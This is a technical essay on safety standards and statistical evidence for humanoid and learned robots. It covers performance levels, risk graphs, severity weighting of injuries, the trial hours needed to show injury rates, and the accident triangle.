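David Brandt of Universal Robots has the opposite worry, that people are being asked to accept too little safety. In the company's *Beyond human imitation*, which Automation World (2026) also published as *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation*, he argues that the promise of humanoids depends on much lower safety than factories require of robot arms, which often work behind fences. Few makers, if any, offer credible figures on how reliably their humanoids stay upright.

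Brandt's company sells robot arms that compete with humanoids, so this view is not neutral. But the concern about falls is sound, and some of the South Koreans surveyed about street robots shared it. A robot weighing over 30 kilograms can injure someone, and a person with their back to it has little chance of getting out of the way. Where there are children or stairs, Brandt would apply the strictest of the five machine-safety grades that limit how often a protective function may fail.

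## Safety integrity levels as failure-rate targets

The five grades that Brandt would apply to humanoids are performance levels (PL), from a (the least demanding) to e. Each level limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures of a safety function, which is a part of the control system that prevents harm, for example by stopping an arm when someone opens a gate. Robot makers already work to these limits, but the limits are not injury targets because they cover failures of a safeguard rather than the number of people hurt.

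### What the levels limit

A safety function starts with a sensor, passes through some logic and ends with whatever controls the power. It fails dangerously when it would no longer protect anyone, as when a gate switch sticks in the closed position. PFH is the average frequency of such failures per hour. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades PFH in performance levels, while the electrical standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use safety integrity levels (SIL). DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, shows how the two scales match:

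| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Example fleet, failures per year at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 400 |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 40 |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 |

The last column assumes one safety function per robot over the fleet's 4 million hours. SIL 4 also exists, but the machinery standards don't use it.

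In *The dual aspects of robot safety*, Brandt (2023) says that most industrial robot applications need a PFH below 10⁻⁶, which means PL d or SIL 2. The limit applies to the whole safety function, including equipment from other suppliers. If a robot's stopping system has a PFH of 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the light curtain that triggers it has a PFH of 5 × 10⁻⁷, each meets the limit alone, but their total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ exceeds it. Brandt also warns against judging safety from videos of robots that stop when they touch a balloon, because these show how sensitive the safety function is but not how reliable it is.

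The calculated failure rate also depends on how the designer defines the safety function. In one of DGUV's examples, opening a door stops five motors, and their combined failure rate may exceed the target. If only two could hurt a person at that door, the designer may leave the other three out of the calculation. This is reasonable for a large fixed machine, but it would rarely help with a mobile robot, because most of its joints can reach a person next to it.

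### How a risk graph sets the level

To find the level a function needs, the designer answers three questions about the hazard, ignoring the protection that the function will provide:

1. Would the injury normally heal (S1), or would it normally be irreversible or fatal (S2)?
2. Are people exposed seldom and briefly (F1), or often or for long periods (F2)? F2 applies if they enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend over a twentieth of the machine's operating time there.
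3. Could a person avoid the harm under some conditions (P1), or hardly ever (P2)?

| Injury | Exposure | Avoidable (P1) | Hardly avoidable (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible (S1) | Seldom and brief (F1) | a | b |
| Reversible (S1) | Frequent or long (F2) | b | c |
| Irreversible or fatal (S2) | Seldom and brief (F1) | c | d |
| Irreversible or fatal (S2) | Frequent or long (F2) | d | e |

Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, worked through these questions for a driverless orchard vehicle that carries picking arms or pollen sprayers. The vehicle weighs 1.9 tonnes fully loaded and drives at up to 3 metres per second. Bell assessed the risk that the moving vehicle would hit or crush someone, but not the risk from the arms' movements.

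Bell rated the severity S2 because a crushing injury would be serious, and the exposure F2 because people were often within 30 metres of the vehicle during the research project. Bell rated the possibility of avoiding harm P1 because people would tend to keep their distance, the vehicle was fairly slow and the orchard had several escape paths. Together, these ratings gave PL d.

For commercial use, only the last answer changed. Bell chose P2 because untrained people might approach the vehicle out of curiosity without understanding how it drives. This raised the required level to PL e, so the same vehicle needed a safety function that failed a tenth as often. Bell suggested keeping people away from the vehicle instead. According to the risk graph, this would bring the required level back to PL d if people were near the vehicle rarely and for less than a twentieth of its operating time.

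A robot in the example fleet that could crush a hand and shares its aisles with workers all day would also need PL d or e, depending on whether the workers could get out of its way.

In the risk graph, changing the injury from reversible to irreversible raises the required level by two grades, which cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10 to 33. The graph does not distinguish between a lost finger and a death, because both are irreversible.

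The graph doesn't use human workers' injury rates. Accident records matter only in an optional last step, in which the designer may lower the level by one grade if accidents on comparable machines are rare and mild. Those machines must have the same risks and safeguards, and the new machine's level can't be lower than theirs, since their good record may be due to their safeguards. In DGUV's example, accidents with paper-cutting guillotines are rare, but existing guillotines already have PL e functions, so a new one needs PL e too. For the same reason, the low accident rate of fenced robots can't justify weaker safety functions on robots without fences.

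### From a failure rate to an injury rate

A dangerous failure hurts someone only if a person needs the protection before anyone finds the fault. The injury rate from failures of one safety function is therefore:

injury rate = PFH × chance that someone is in the way × chance that they fail to avoid contact × chance that the contact injures them

If a protective stop fails dangerously at the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour and each of the three chances is one half, the rate is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per robot-hour, or one injury every two years for the example fleet. Warehouse workers have 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ recordable injuries per hour, 176 times that rate. Even if every dangerous failure injured someone, the fleet would have 4 injuries a year, compared with 88 for human workers over the same hours.

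On this comparison, PL d is at least 22 times stricter than the human rate. Even PL b, meant for fairly minor hazards, is about twice as strict. But the comparison makes the robot look safer than it is, for several reasons.

On the earlier assumption, the comparable human figure is only 8.8 injuries a year, about twice the fleet's 4 dangerous failures. Those 4 failures cover only one safety function per robot. If each robot had ten functions at the PL d limit, the fleet could have 40 dangerous failures a year.

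PFH also leaves out injuries that happen while the safety function is working. If a worker steps out half a metre in front of a robot that needs a metre to stop, the robot will hit them even though the sensor detects them and the brakes engage. If this happened once in every million of the fleet's 10 million yearly aisle passes, it would cause 10 collisions a year, more than all the failures that PL d allows for a single function.

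Robots compare least favourably with human workers on deaths. If one dangerous failure in 20 killed someone, a fleet at the PL d limit would cause 0.2 deaths a year, three times as many as American workers would suffer over the same hours. At the PL e limit, it would cause 0.02. That limit, 10⁻⁷ per hour, is the same as the less strict of the two European railway targets.

On the other hand, real failure rates may be well below the calculated ones. In *Conservatism in Safety*, a safety engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices explains that SN29500, a widely used collection of component failure rates, may include a safety margin of about a factor of ten, although nobody seems to know for certain. The engineer wonders whether robots have become too safe, and so too expensive to replace people in dangerous jobs. This is a fair concern about extra margins in hardware calculations, but it is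 a weaker argument for robots with learned behavior, because those calculations leave out the errors that matter most.

### Failures with nothing broken

Engineers divide failures into random and systematic ones. Random failures happen when a part wears out or breaks, and engineers can estimate their rate from experience with similar parts. They reduce the danger from these failures with self-tests and a second channel that takes over if the first fails. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, design or software, and the railway rules also treat them separately.

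PFH is essentially a calculation about random failures. ISO 13849-1 deals with systematic failures by requiring written specifications, reviews and tests that become stricter at higher levels. DGUV warns that even an excellent calculated failure rate doesn't help if someone uses the product incorrectly or in the wrong environment.

When a trained model mistakes a crouching worker for a box, no component has failed, so the error doesn't affect the PFH. A disciplined development process also helps less than it does with ordinary software, because nobody can describe every way a person in a warehouse might look, or check the model line by line against such a description.

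A builder could try to give the model an hourly failure rate anyway:

dangerous errors per hour = encounters per hour × chance of a dangerous error per encounter

The example robots pass someone 2.5 times an hour on average. A model that dangerously misjudged one pass in 10,000 would make 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ such errors an hour, which is too many even for PL a. To meet the PL d limit, it could misjudge no more than one pass in 2.5 million. If a test showed that the model met this rate, the result would hold only for the conditions tested.

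Bell's pedestrian detectors show how hard this is. Bell tried several methods, including neural networks, and the most robust was a much simpler rule that looked for very bright laser reflections from the strips on high-visibility vests. Within 4 metres, it found every vest in the test and raised no false alarms. But the vehicle covers 4 metres in 1.3 seconds at full speed. The rule also can't detect someone without a vest, so it would be most likely to miss the curious visitors who were the reason the requirement rose to PL e.

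*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the IEEE study group's report, recommends that robot makers borrow the kind of analysis in ISO 21448, a car safety standard. This kind of analysis is uncommon in robotics. It would find more of the situations that a model might misjudge, but it wouldn't by itself show how often they occur.

### A simple safety layer around the learned controller

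The usual answer is to keep the learned model out of the safety function, a principle reflected in the title of EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). The model controls where the robot goes and what it picks up, while a separate and much simpler system monitors a few quantities and overrides the model when one goes out of range. DGUV's list of standard functions includes limits on speed, torque and position. A laser scanner can trigger a stop without recognising a person because it reacts to anything that comes too close. Engineers can then calculate a PFH for the scanner, logic and brakes, however badly the model performs.

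This works well for a wheeled robot that can stop whenever someone comes near. It works less well when the danger doesn't depend on speed or distance. A robot can move slowly, stay in its permitted area and still drop a box from the top shelf. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them, so its safety layer can't stop it at a fixed distance from the person.

A cautious layer can also stop the robot too often. Brandt points out that needless stops reduce output and give people a reason to bypass the safety function. Taping over a sensor doesn't change its calculated PFH, although designers are supposed to consider such foreseeable misuse.

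Legged robots have a more basic problem, since cutting the power can make them fall. Engineers call an immediate power cut a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, then cuts it, but for a legged robot this is safe only if it can reach a stable position first.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how a safeguard created a new hazard for Digit, the company's humanoid for factories and warehouses. By the third generation, Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost communication with the controller. The next version had a category 1 stop and an onboard safety controller that could intervene if the main software made a bad decision. Agility still kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

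Even with the safety controller on board, a humanoid that has to stop without falling must sense its own movement, plan its next steps and carry them out, so the safety function depends on the sort of complicated control it was supposed to supervise. Prather and Keller note that there is no standard test for safety functions that keep a robot balanced. They also consider failures per hour a poor measure of balance, because the chance of a fall depends on what the robot is doing and what it is standing on. A robot that spends most of its day standing still on a flat floor could have a low hourly failure rate and still fall often on ramps.

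In Automation World, Brandt puts the minimum for preventing falls at PL c in a controlled workplace, where people wear protective footwear and there are no children or stairs. This assumes that injuries would be reversible. If every dangerous failure caused a fall, the example fleet could have 12 falls a year at that level. Brandt considers a falling robot able to injure someone if it weighs at least 30 kilograms. The assumption of reversible injuries seems reasonable at that weight, but the average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey weighs 66 kilograms. If a robot that heavy could permanently injure a person it fell on, the risk graph would require PL e, at which the fleet could have 0.4 falls a year.

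### Standards and makers' claims in late 2026

The rules for such robots are mostly unfinished.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in safety functions | In development in mid-2026 |
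| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Legal requirements for machines in the EU | Replaces the Machinery Directive in early 2027 |

ISO 10218 is the most settled of these standards. According to Prather and Keller, it requires PL d or SIL 2 for the typical highest-risk safety functions, which gives builders a clear target for the hardware that stops an arm. It doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around.

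According to ISO, the planned standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It therefore wouldn't apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home. This part of the standard covers only the robot itself, and a second part will cover installing the robot for a particular job.

The missing standards matter legally in Europe because, under the Machinery Directive, regulators presume that a machine is safe if it follows a product standard the EU has officially listed. Without such a standard, the maker has to justify its safeguards through its own risk assessment. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project that began in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard, but the new regulation will probably take effect before the standard is ready.

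The technical specification on AI could have the greatest effect on learned robots. Agility, which is contributing to it, wants developers to measure how well an AI safety function performs, including how well it detects its own failures, and to keep monitoring it after deployment. This would address the gap that PFH leaves. But a measured error rate would still need a limit, which could come from the human injury record.

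Agility did not wait for these documents before unveiling Digit 5 in September 2026, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting makes sense for a robot that might otherwise fall. Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), so it is about twice as heavy as the average humanoid.

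"Safely alongside people" is also a narrower claim than it sounds, because Agility defines cooperative safety as sharing a space with people at a safe distance, which doesn't include touching them or handing them things.

Digit 5 departs from the simple safety layer. Agility runs its person detection on an NVIDIA computer designed for AI, so the safeguard itself may depend on a model that can misjudge a scene. This could well protect people better than a scanner that can't tell a person from a pallet, because the robot would make fewer needless stops and could react earlier. But a PFH for the computer and sensors wouldn't include the model's mistakes. NVIDIA (2026) offers an inspection laboratory that is useful in helping its partners prepare for certification, but an independent body issues the certificate.

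Neither Agility's account of its safety design nor the Claims Journal article gives a performance level or an error rate for detecting people. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but the earlier models had to work behind barriers. Even 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure would be weak evidence that a safety function meets PL d, because a function that failed ten times as often as PL d allows would still have a 52% chance of having none in that time.

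## Weighting by severity and irreversibility, and the trials this requires

The risk graph for safety functions sets a stricter limit when an injury would be permanent. A recordable injury rate does not reflect that difference, because a cut that needs stitches and a crushed hand each count as one case. A fleet could therefore lower its rate by eliminating cuts even if it crushed more hands.

Counting every injury equally can change whether a robot appears to increase or reduce harm. Burtch and colleagues studied Amazon warehouses and found that those with robots had fewer severe injuries but more minor ones. If half the injuries were severe beforehand, the total number rose by about 19%. But if a severe injury also counts ten times as much as a minor one, total harm fell by 29%. With the same initial split, total harm fell as long as a severe injury is at least about twice as bad as a minor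 one, which is hard to dispute.

### Where severity weights come from

A severity weight is a multiplier applied to each kind of injury when adding up harms. Several fields have produced such weights, which measure different things.

Crash researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable), mainly by their threat to life. Losing a finger gets a low grade because it is rarely fatal, even though it is permanent. The grades only rank injuries, so their sums aren't meaningful. The US Department of Transportation converts the grades to weights by valuing the prevention of a grade 1 injury at 0.3% of the value of preventing a death, a grade 3 injury at 10.5% and a grade 5 injury at 59.3%.

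Health economists use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life:

DALYs = years of life lost + (disability weight × years with the disability)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a broken wrist has a disability weight of 0.1 for three months and a lost finger has a weight of 0.02 for 40 years. The wrist amounts to 0.025 DALYs and the finger to 0.8, so losing a finger counts as much as breaking 32 wrists. A death with 40 years of life left counts as 40 DALYs, the same as 50 lost fingers. The method counts the death of an 85-year-old for much less, which would make it a questionable basis for a target for care robots.

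British railways combine deaths and injuries into a single measure called "fatalities and weighted injuries". A death counts as 1, and an injury on a legal list of serious injuries, which includes most fractures and amputations, counts as 0.1. A lesser injury that the employer must report to the regulator counts as 0.005, and any other injury as 0.001. In the EU's railway targets, a serious injury counts as 0.1 and a minor one as 0.

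Compensation law sets its own prices for injuries. US federal employees who lose an arm receive a share of their wages for 312 weeks, compared with 244 weeks for a hand, 75 for a thumb and 15 for a little finger, so a hand counts for about 16 times as much as a little finger. These payments suit an insurer better than a regulator because they rise with the victim's salary, so injuring a manager would count for more than injuring a picker.

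The schemes can give the same injury very different weights. A lost finger counts as a tenth of a death on the railway scale and a fiftieth in the DALY example. The calculations below use weights of 0.001 for a recordable case without days away from work, 0.01 for a days-away case and 1 for a death. The 0.01 weight is crude, since days-away cases range from injuries that need a single day off work to the loss of an arm.

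### Whether permanent injuries deserve extra weight

One reason to give permanent injuries extra weight is that compensation can support a worker while a wrist heals but can't replace a hand. A permanent injury also rules out plans the victim hasn't made yet. A 20-year-old picker with a damaged hand can no longer become a surgeon or a violinist, and a weight based on how an average person views the disability may not account for that loss.

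The weights may also be wrong. If a regulator underestimates how bad an injury is, the mistake does more lasting harm when the injury is permanent, because the people hurt before the weight is corrected will not recover.

The main objection to an extra weight for permanence is that it counts duration twice. In the DALY example, the lost finger outweighs the broken wrist only because it lasts for 40 years. Multiplying it by five for being permanent would make it equal to 160 broken wrists instead of 32. A company that could afford to prevent either one lost finger or 100 broken wrists would then prevent the lost finger, although the wrists would take away three times as many years of healthy life. The boundary between permanent and temporary injuries is also awkward, since a back injury that hurts for 15 years and then clears up would get no extra weight, while a small permanent scar would.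 People also adapt to many permanent disabilities better than they expected, so weights based on the fears of healthy people may already be too high.

The objection is convincing for DALYs, which include duration. It doesn't apply to the Abbreviated Injury Scale or to a count of days-away cases, which mostly leave duration out, so a target based on either needs some adjustment for permanent harm.

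Irreversibility also affects what an operator should try first. If a slow, light arm bruises 20 people, the operator can correct the fault and all 20 will recover, but correcting a heavy arm that has crushed 20 hands protects only people who have not yet been hurt. This supports a separate cap on permanent injuries, especially early in a deployment, more than a larger multiplier.

### The rule of three

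Whatever the weights, an operator needs enough hours to show that a limit is met. Suppose injuries occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of having none in T hours is e^(−rT). After a clean record, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

To show with 95% confidence that its injury rate is no higher than the human rate, a robot fleet must run without injury for as many hours as it would take human workers to have an expected three injuries. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

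| Harm and human rate per hour | No events | One event | No events, ten times safer than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable case, 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 260,000 hours (24 days) | 410,000 hours (38 days) | 2.6 million hours (8 months) |
| Days-away case, 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 750,000 hours (68 days) | 1.2 million hours (108 days) | 7.5 million hours (1.9 years) |
| Death, 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ | 182 million hours (45 years) | 288 million hours (72 years) | 1.8 billion hours (about 450 years) |

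The times in brackets are for the example fleet, and the injury rates are averages for private industry. The fleet would need only 12 injury-free days if the benchmark were the higher warehousing rate, but four months if it were an estimate of harm to others that is a tenth of the warehousing rate.

Allowing one injury makes the required trial 58% longer, because the chance of seeing no more than one injury falls to 5% only when the expected number reaches 4.74. The operator must decide in advance how many injuries to allow. If it plans an injury-free trial and then, after an injury, extends it to the length required when one is allowed, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human workers has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

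Requiring robots to be safer than humans by some factor multiplies the test hours by that factor. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) applies the same rule to fatal car accidents and considers limits between 20 and 1,000 times stricter than the human rate. Even a factor of 20 would require about 900 years of testing by the example fleet.

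Most good fleets would also fail a trial that allows no injuries. A fleet with half the human rate of recordable cases would have a 22% chance of completing the 24-day trial without one. A fairer trial would last about 1.7 million hours, or five months, and allow up to 12 recordable cases. The same fleet would pass that trial 82% of the time, while a fleet with the human rate would still pass 5% of the time. If the robots were 20% safer than people, the trial would take about 2.7 years.

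A trial finishes sooner with more robots. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that 10,000 cars can cover in six weeks a distance that would take 100 cars more than 12 years. 100,000 warehouse robots could complete the 182 million hours in under six months. But if they were no safer than human workers, the trial would probably kill about three people.

### The cost of adding harms together

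A weighted total needs far more hours than a plain count because a few rare, heavy events dominate it. The expected number of events in a class with rate r is rT. For independent events, the variance of that number is also rT, and multiplying each event by a weight w multiplies the variance by w². Across all classes, the weighted total therefore has an expected value of T × sum(wr) and a variance of T × sum(w²r). Dividing the variance by the square of the expected value gives:

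squared relative error = sum(w²r) / (T × (sum wr)²)

| Class of harm | Rate per hour | Weight | Share of weighted harm | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable, no days away | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 11.7% | 0.04% |
| Days away | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 62.5% | 2.4% |
| Death | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 25.8% | 97.6% |

With these rates, sum(wr) is 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ and sum(w²r) is 1.69 × 10⁻⁸. For a relative error of 20%, the squared error is 0.04, so:

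T = 1.69 × 10⁻⁸ / (0.04 × (6.4 × 10⁻⁸)²) ≈ 103 million hours

The example fleet would take 26 years to estimate weighted harm as precisely as it could estimate the rate of recordable cases from a plain count in six to seven months. The plain count needs 25 cases, which take 2.2 million hours. Weighted harm takes longer because deaths cause nearly all of its uncertainty, although they make up only a quarter of the total.

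The required trial hours depend on the weights. If days-away cases counted 0.005 instead of 0.01, deaths would be a larger share of the weighted total and the requirement would double to about 214 million hours.

The 20% is one standard error, so the estimate would be off by more than 20% about a third of the time. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses a stricter standard, a 95% chance of being within 20%, which takes 96 events instead of 25. By that standard, the plain count needs 8.4 million hours and the weighted total needs about 400 million, or 99 years.

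Even these figures are a little optimistic. At human rates, 103 million hours would include 1.7 deaths on average, with an 18% chance of none. The usual bell-curve formulas work badly with such small numbers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes this criticism of estimates for self-driving cars by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, and proposes a method designed for between zero and ten fatal crashes.

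### One weighted total or a limit for each class

The alternative is to set a separate limit for each class of harm, which keeps rare deaths out of the estimate of common injuries. The error in a weighted total of the two nonfatal classes falls to 20% after 4.5 million hours, a little over a year for the fleet, compared with 26 years when deaths are included.

Separate limits also prevent trades that most people would reject. In the example below, the robot column is invented.

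| Harm per year | Human workers | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable cases without days away | 30 | 10 |
| Days-away cases | 16 | 4 |
| Deaths | 0.066 | 0.2 |
| Weighted total | 0.256 | 0.25 |

The robots pass on the weighted total even though they kill people three times as often. This would also be hard to detect in practice, because the fleet would have no deaths in 82% of years. In those years its recorded total would be about 0.05, and the operator could sincerely report that the robots were five times safer than people.

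One argument for a single total is that someone has to make trade-offs between severe and minor injuries anyway. A fleet that prevents 12 injuries a year serious enough to require days away from work, but causes five more minor cuts, is clearly an improvement, yet a strict limit on minor injuries could ban it. Separate limits also make a good fleet more likely to fail by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

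It seems best to use the weighted total to choose between designs or decide whether robots are worth having, and to use separate limits to decide whether a fleet may operate. The limit on minor injuries can be fairly loose. A limit on deaths is needed even though data from a single fleet can't show statistically that the fleet meets it, because engineering evidence can still show that a robot is likely to exceed it.

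### How many trials robots get today

Robot researchers rarely run enough trials to measure success rates precisely, let alone injury rates. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 with experiments on a real robot, 19 do not state the number of trials. Among papers that report trials per task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Abuelsamen calculates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials.

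Recent experiments are only slightly larger. *SHAPE* (2026) used 20 trials per task. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) used 30, and its best method assembled a gear in 25 of them. The success rate was 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 93%.

A perfect score in a few dozen trials is very weak evidence of safety. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), gives the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. If each trial lasts a minute, 50 trials without an injury show only that the robot injures someone less than 3.6 times an hour, a limit about 300,000 times the human rate of recordable cases.

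Automated testing helps, but not enough. Gao and colleagues describe a test station, AutoEval, that runs about 850 attempts a day at opening and closing a drawer with hardly any human help. One such station running day and night would need 30 years to reach 260,000 hours, and those hours would not include anyone walking past the robot.

Success scores can also hide the events that matter for safety. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tests, describes a run that counts as a success although the robot first put the wrong object in the bin, so its software also logs unintended collisions. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a failure if the robot either misses its goal or breaks a safety constraint. This stops a robot from looking safe by giving up early, but it gives a missed goal the same weight as a dangerous movement.

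This problem long predates learned robots. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA showed that statistical testing of life-critical software would take an exorbitant amount of time. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Littlewood and Strigini argued against relying on such tests in 1993. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites their result and adds that engineers usually redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, so the data from before the failure describe the old design.

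Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they match the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they were 20% safer, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need 11 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 500 years. As with warehouse robots, injury rates are easier to test than death rates, and 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

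Some engineers hope to avoid testing over such distances by using redundant systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that testing a car's sensing system as a whole would take over a billion hours of driving, and proposes combining three subsystems by majority vote, so that two can correct an error in the third. This can greatly reduce the testing needed if the subsystems fail independently. Two independent detectors that each miss one person in 10,000 would both miss the same person once in 100 million. But if the second detector misses 1% of the people the first one misses, both miss about one person in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers can't demonstrate independence at the level required. Detectors trained on similar images seem especially likely to share mistakes.

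### Ways to need fewer hours

**Prior evidence.** An operator who already has good reason to trust a robot needs less testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a car meets an engineering goal 100 times stricter than the human death rate. They then assume the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with it. When no failures occur, their result is approximately:

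T = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (limit − goal)

Here θ is the confidence in the goal before testing, and the 19 comes from the required 95% confidence. The rule of three, which ignores prior confidence, requires the cars to drive 275 million miles without a death. They need 69 million miles if θ is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

For the example fleet, strong prior confidence would shorten the test for days-away cases from 68 days to 17, and the test for deaths from 45 years to about 11. But the 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and are easier to verify. For a warehouse robot, these subsystems would justify confidence about collisions but not about dropped boxes.

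A new version of the software can undo much of the reduction in testing. After 69 million miles with the old version, Zhao and colleagues would require another 19 million if they were 99% sure that the new one was no worse, but about 170 million if they were only 80% sure. In the fleet's test for days-away cases, these correspond to about 5 and 42 extra days. An operator that retrained its robots every month and was 80% sure of each update would replace each version before it had finished testing it.

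Simulation can test a robot cheaply over millions of hours, but the results are useful only if the simulated robot and people behave like real ones. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 on the real arm. Errors can also make a robot look better than it is. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), 5 of 200 simulated scenes counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had meaningfully acted, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. An error of that size may be tolerable when measuring a 60% success rate, but it would be much larger than an injury rate.

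Simulated people are probably the weakest part of a warehouse simulation. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) tested learned models of human driving and found that they often misjudged the probability of rare behaviour by several orders of magnitude. It argues that the chance of a safety violation by a robot near people must be at most 10⁻⁸ in each ten-second period. This works out to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, close to the human rate of days-away cases. A warehouse simulation would therefore need to model workers' behaviour accurately at probabilities this low, where the driving models failed.

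Pairing simulated trials with real ones is safer because the real trials reveal the simulator's errors. According to Abuelsamen, pairing can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the two sets of results agree closely, but it doesn't reduce the number when they are unrelated.

In importance sampling, testers stage dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal work and then scale the results down. Suppose a worker steps out just in front of a robot in one of every 10,000 aisle passes. If the builder stages this 1,000 times with a dummy and the robot hits it 10 times, the estimated collision rate is 1% of one in 10,000, or one per million passes. The fleet makes 10 million passes a year, so it would take about a year to see 10 such collisions in normal work.

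The estimate depends on the one-in-10,000 figure being accurate. If workers step out five times as often, the fleet will have 50 collisions a year instead of 10. The estimate also leaves out every dangerous situation that the builder didn't think to stage. Sampling by computer can search more widely, but *RADIUM* (2024) notes that importance sampling works poorly when many things can vary at once, because the rare failures are then spread thinly across a vast number of combinations. This applies to a robot that works from camera images in a busy aisle.

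Sequential tests let an evaluator check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough, with rules that control the extra risk of a dangerous fleet passing by luck. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-length test when comparing two robot policies. This saving doesn't apply to proving that injuries are rare. Until the rule of three is satisfied, a fleet as dangerous as human workers has more than a 5% chance of having caused no injuries, so no valid test based only on the injury count can approve a fleet sooner at 95% confidence. A sequential test can still reject a dangerous fleet early, which may prevent several injuries.

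*Beyond Binary Success* reduces the number of trials needed partly by scoring how far a robot got with a task instead of only whether it finished. Safety trials could similarly score near misses, which are far more common than injuries, but this works only if near misses predict the injuries that the target is meant to limit.

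## Minor incidents as predictors of severe harm

Near misses are appealing as predictors because an operator could count bumps and dropped boxes for a few months and use the counts to estimate how often its robots will break a bone. The idea dates from the 1930s.

### The accident triangle

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich believed that all three kinds of accident have mostly the same causes, so a company that dealt with the causes of the accidents that injure nobody would also prevent the major injury.

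Frank Bird, a safety director at a steel company who later worked for an insurer, produced two more triangles. According to Germain and Clark (2007), two of Bird's colleagues, the first was based on 90,000 incidents at the steel company between 1959 and 1965. The second, from 1969, was based on 1,753,498 accidents at 297 companies. Companies rarely report near misses, so Bird's team estimated their number from interviews.

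| Triangle | Worst injuries | Minor injuries | Property damage | No injury or damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 | 29 | Not separated | 300 |
| Bird, steel company | 1 | 100 | 500 | Not counted |
| Bird, 1969 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 600 |

Bird's two ratios of minor to severe injuries differ by a factor of ten, although different definitions of a severe injury may explain part of the gap.

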